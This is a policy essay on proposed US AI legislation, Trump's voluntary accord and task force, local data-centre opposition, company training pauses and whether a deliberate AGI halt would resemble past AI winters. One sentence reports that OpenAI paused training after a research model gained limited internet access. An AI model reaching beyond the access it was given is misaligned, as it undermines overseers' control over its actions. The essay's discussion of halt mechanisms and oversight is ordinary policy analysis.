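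In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three federal proposals. All would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations to test models, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of development. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, or what goes into developing them. The centre could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect ban fully automated AI research. Regulating development matters for AGI because a rule about releases cannot by itself stop a company from building AGI and using it privately.

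The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties for violations and emergency powers for a "serious and immediate danger". The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would begin in the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human AI researchers before then.

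Congress has a poor record of acting quickly on AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. At about the same time, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a call by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, but gave no timetable for a vote on any of them. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

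The proposals have nevertheless become stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators still wanted to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

Trump then chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls and independent audits, which he called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the text leaves open the possibility that these steps could later become law. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and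 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, who may well expose dangers but cannot order a company to stop.

These events cast doubt on Borretti's claim that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. Their leaders met the president and the Speaker of the House and left with a voluntary agreement. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today.

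Local governments can refuse permission for data centres. Rugaber and colleagues describe opposition from both parties in communities across the United States. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data-centre applications for a year. That month Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing land for a huge project, but the developer continued planning to build outside the city limits. Local refusals can delay construction and make it more expensive. They would limit AI nationally only if so many places refused that developers ran out of sites with enough electricity, and even then some of the work could move abroad.

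Companies can also pause their own work. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A leading laboratory can therefore interrupt its most important work at short notice and survive, but both pauses were brief and OpenAI's rivals did not have to join them.

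There is still no international agreement that would halt AI. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. His call has no legal force, and such a framework need not include a power to stop AI.

### A halt by choice is not a winter

Unlike the sponsors who caused the AI winters, a government that halted AI because it was dangerous would be giving up something it believed could work, and so would every company it stopped. The temptation to resume would therefore be much greater. Nobody had to enforce the winter of the late 1980s, because few people wanted to pay for another expert system, but a government would have to enforce a halt against people who expected to make a fortune by breaking it.

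A halt would also end under different conditions from a winter. A winter ends when somebody shows that the technology is worth funding, and Hinton's small group in Toronto was free to keep trying until it succeeded. A halt could end because researchers had found a convincing way to make AGI safe, but also because voters chose a different government or one state caught another cheating. Work could then resume quickly, since the data centres, published methods and trained models would still exist and many researchers would be eager to return.

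However, a long halt would slow the supply of better hardware in a way the old winters did not, because AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chip makers would have less money and less reason to develop the next generation.

Disappointment with AI could make a deliberate halt easier or harder. After a crash, AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and fewer workers and investors would be hurt by a ban. But politicians would have less reason to pass one, because a technology that has just failed to meet expectations does not look very dangerous.

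The United States could probably hold up frontier AI development for several years on its own, because it has most of the world's AI computing power and strong influence over the supply of chips. With China's agreement, it could cover more than four-fifths of the computing power installed since 2022. Anyone who argues that AGI cannot be stopped has to explain why the two governments could not do this. The claim that they will not want to is a prediction about politics, and a few elections or a serious accident could prove it wrong. Preventing AGI permanently would be far harder, because every later government would have to renew the decision even as AGI became cheaper to build.
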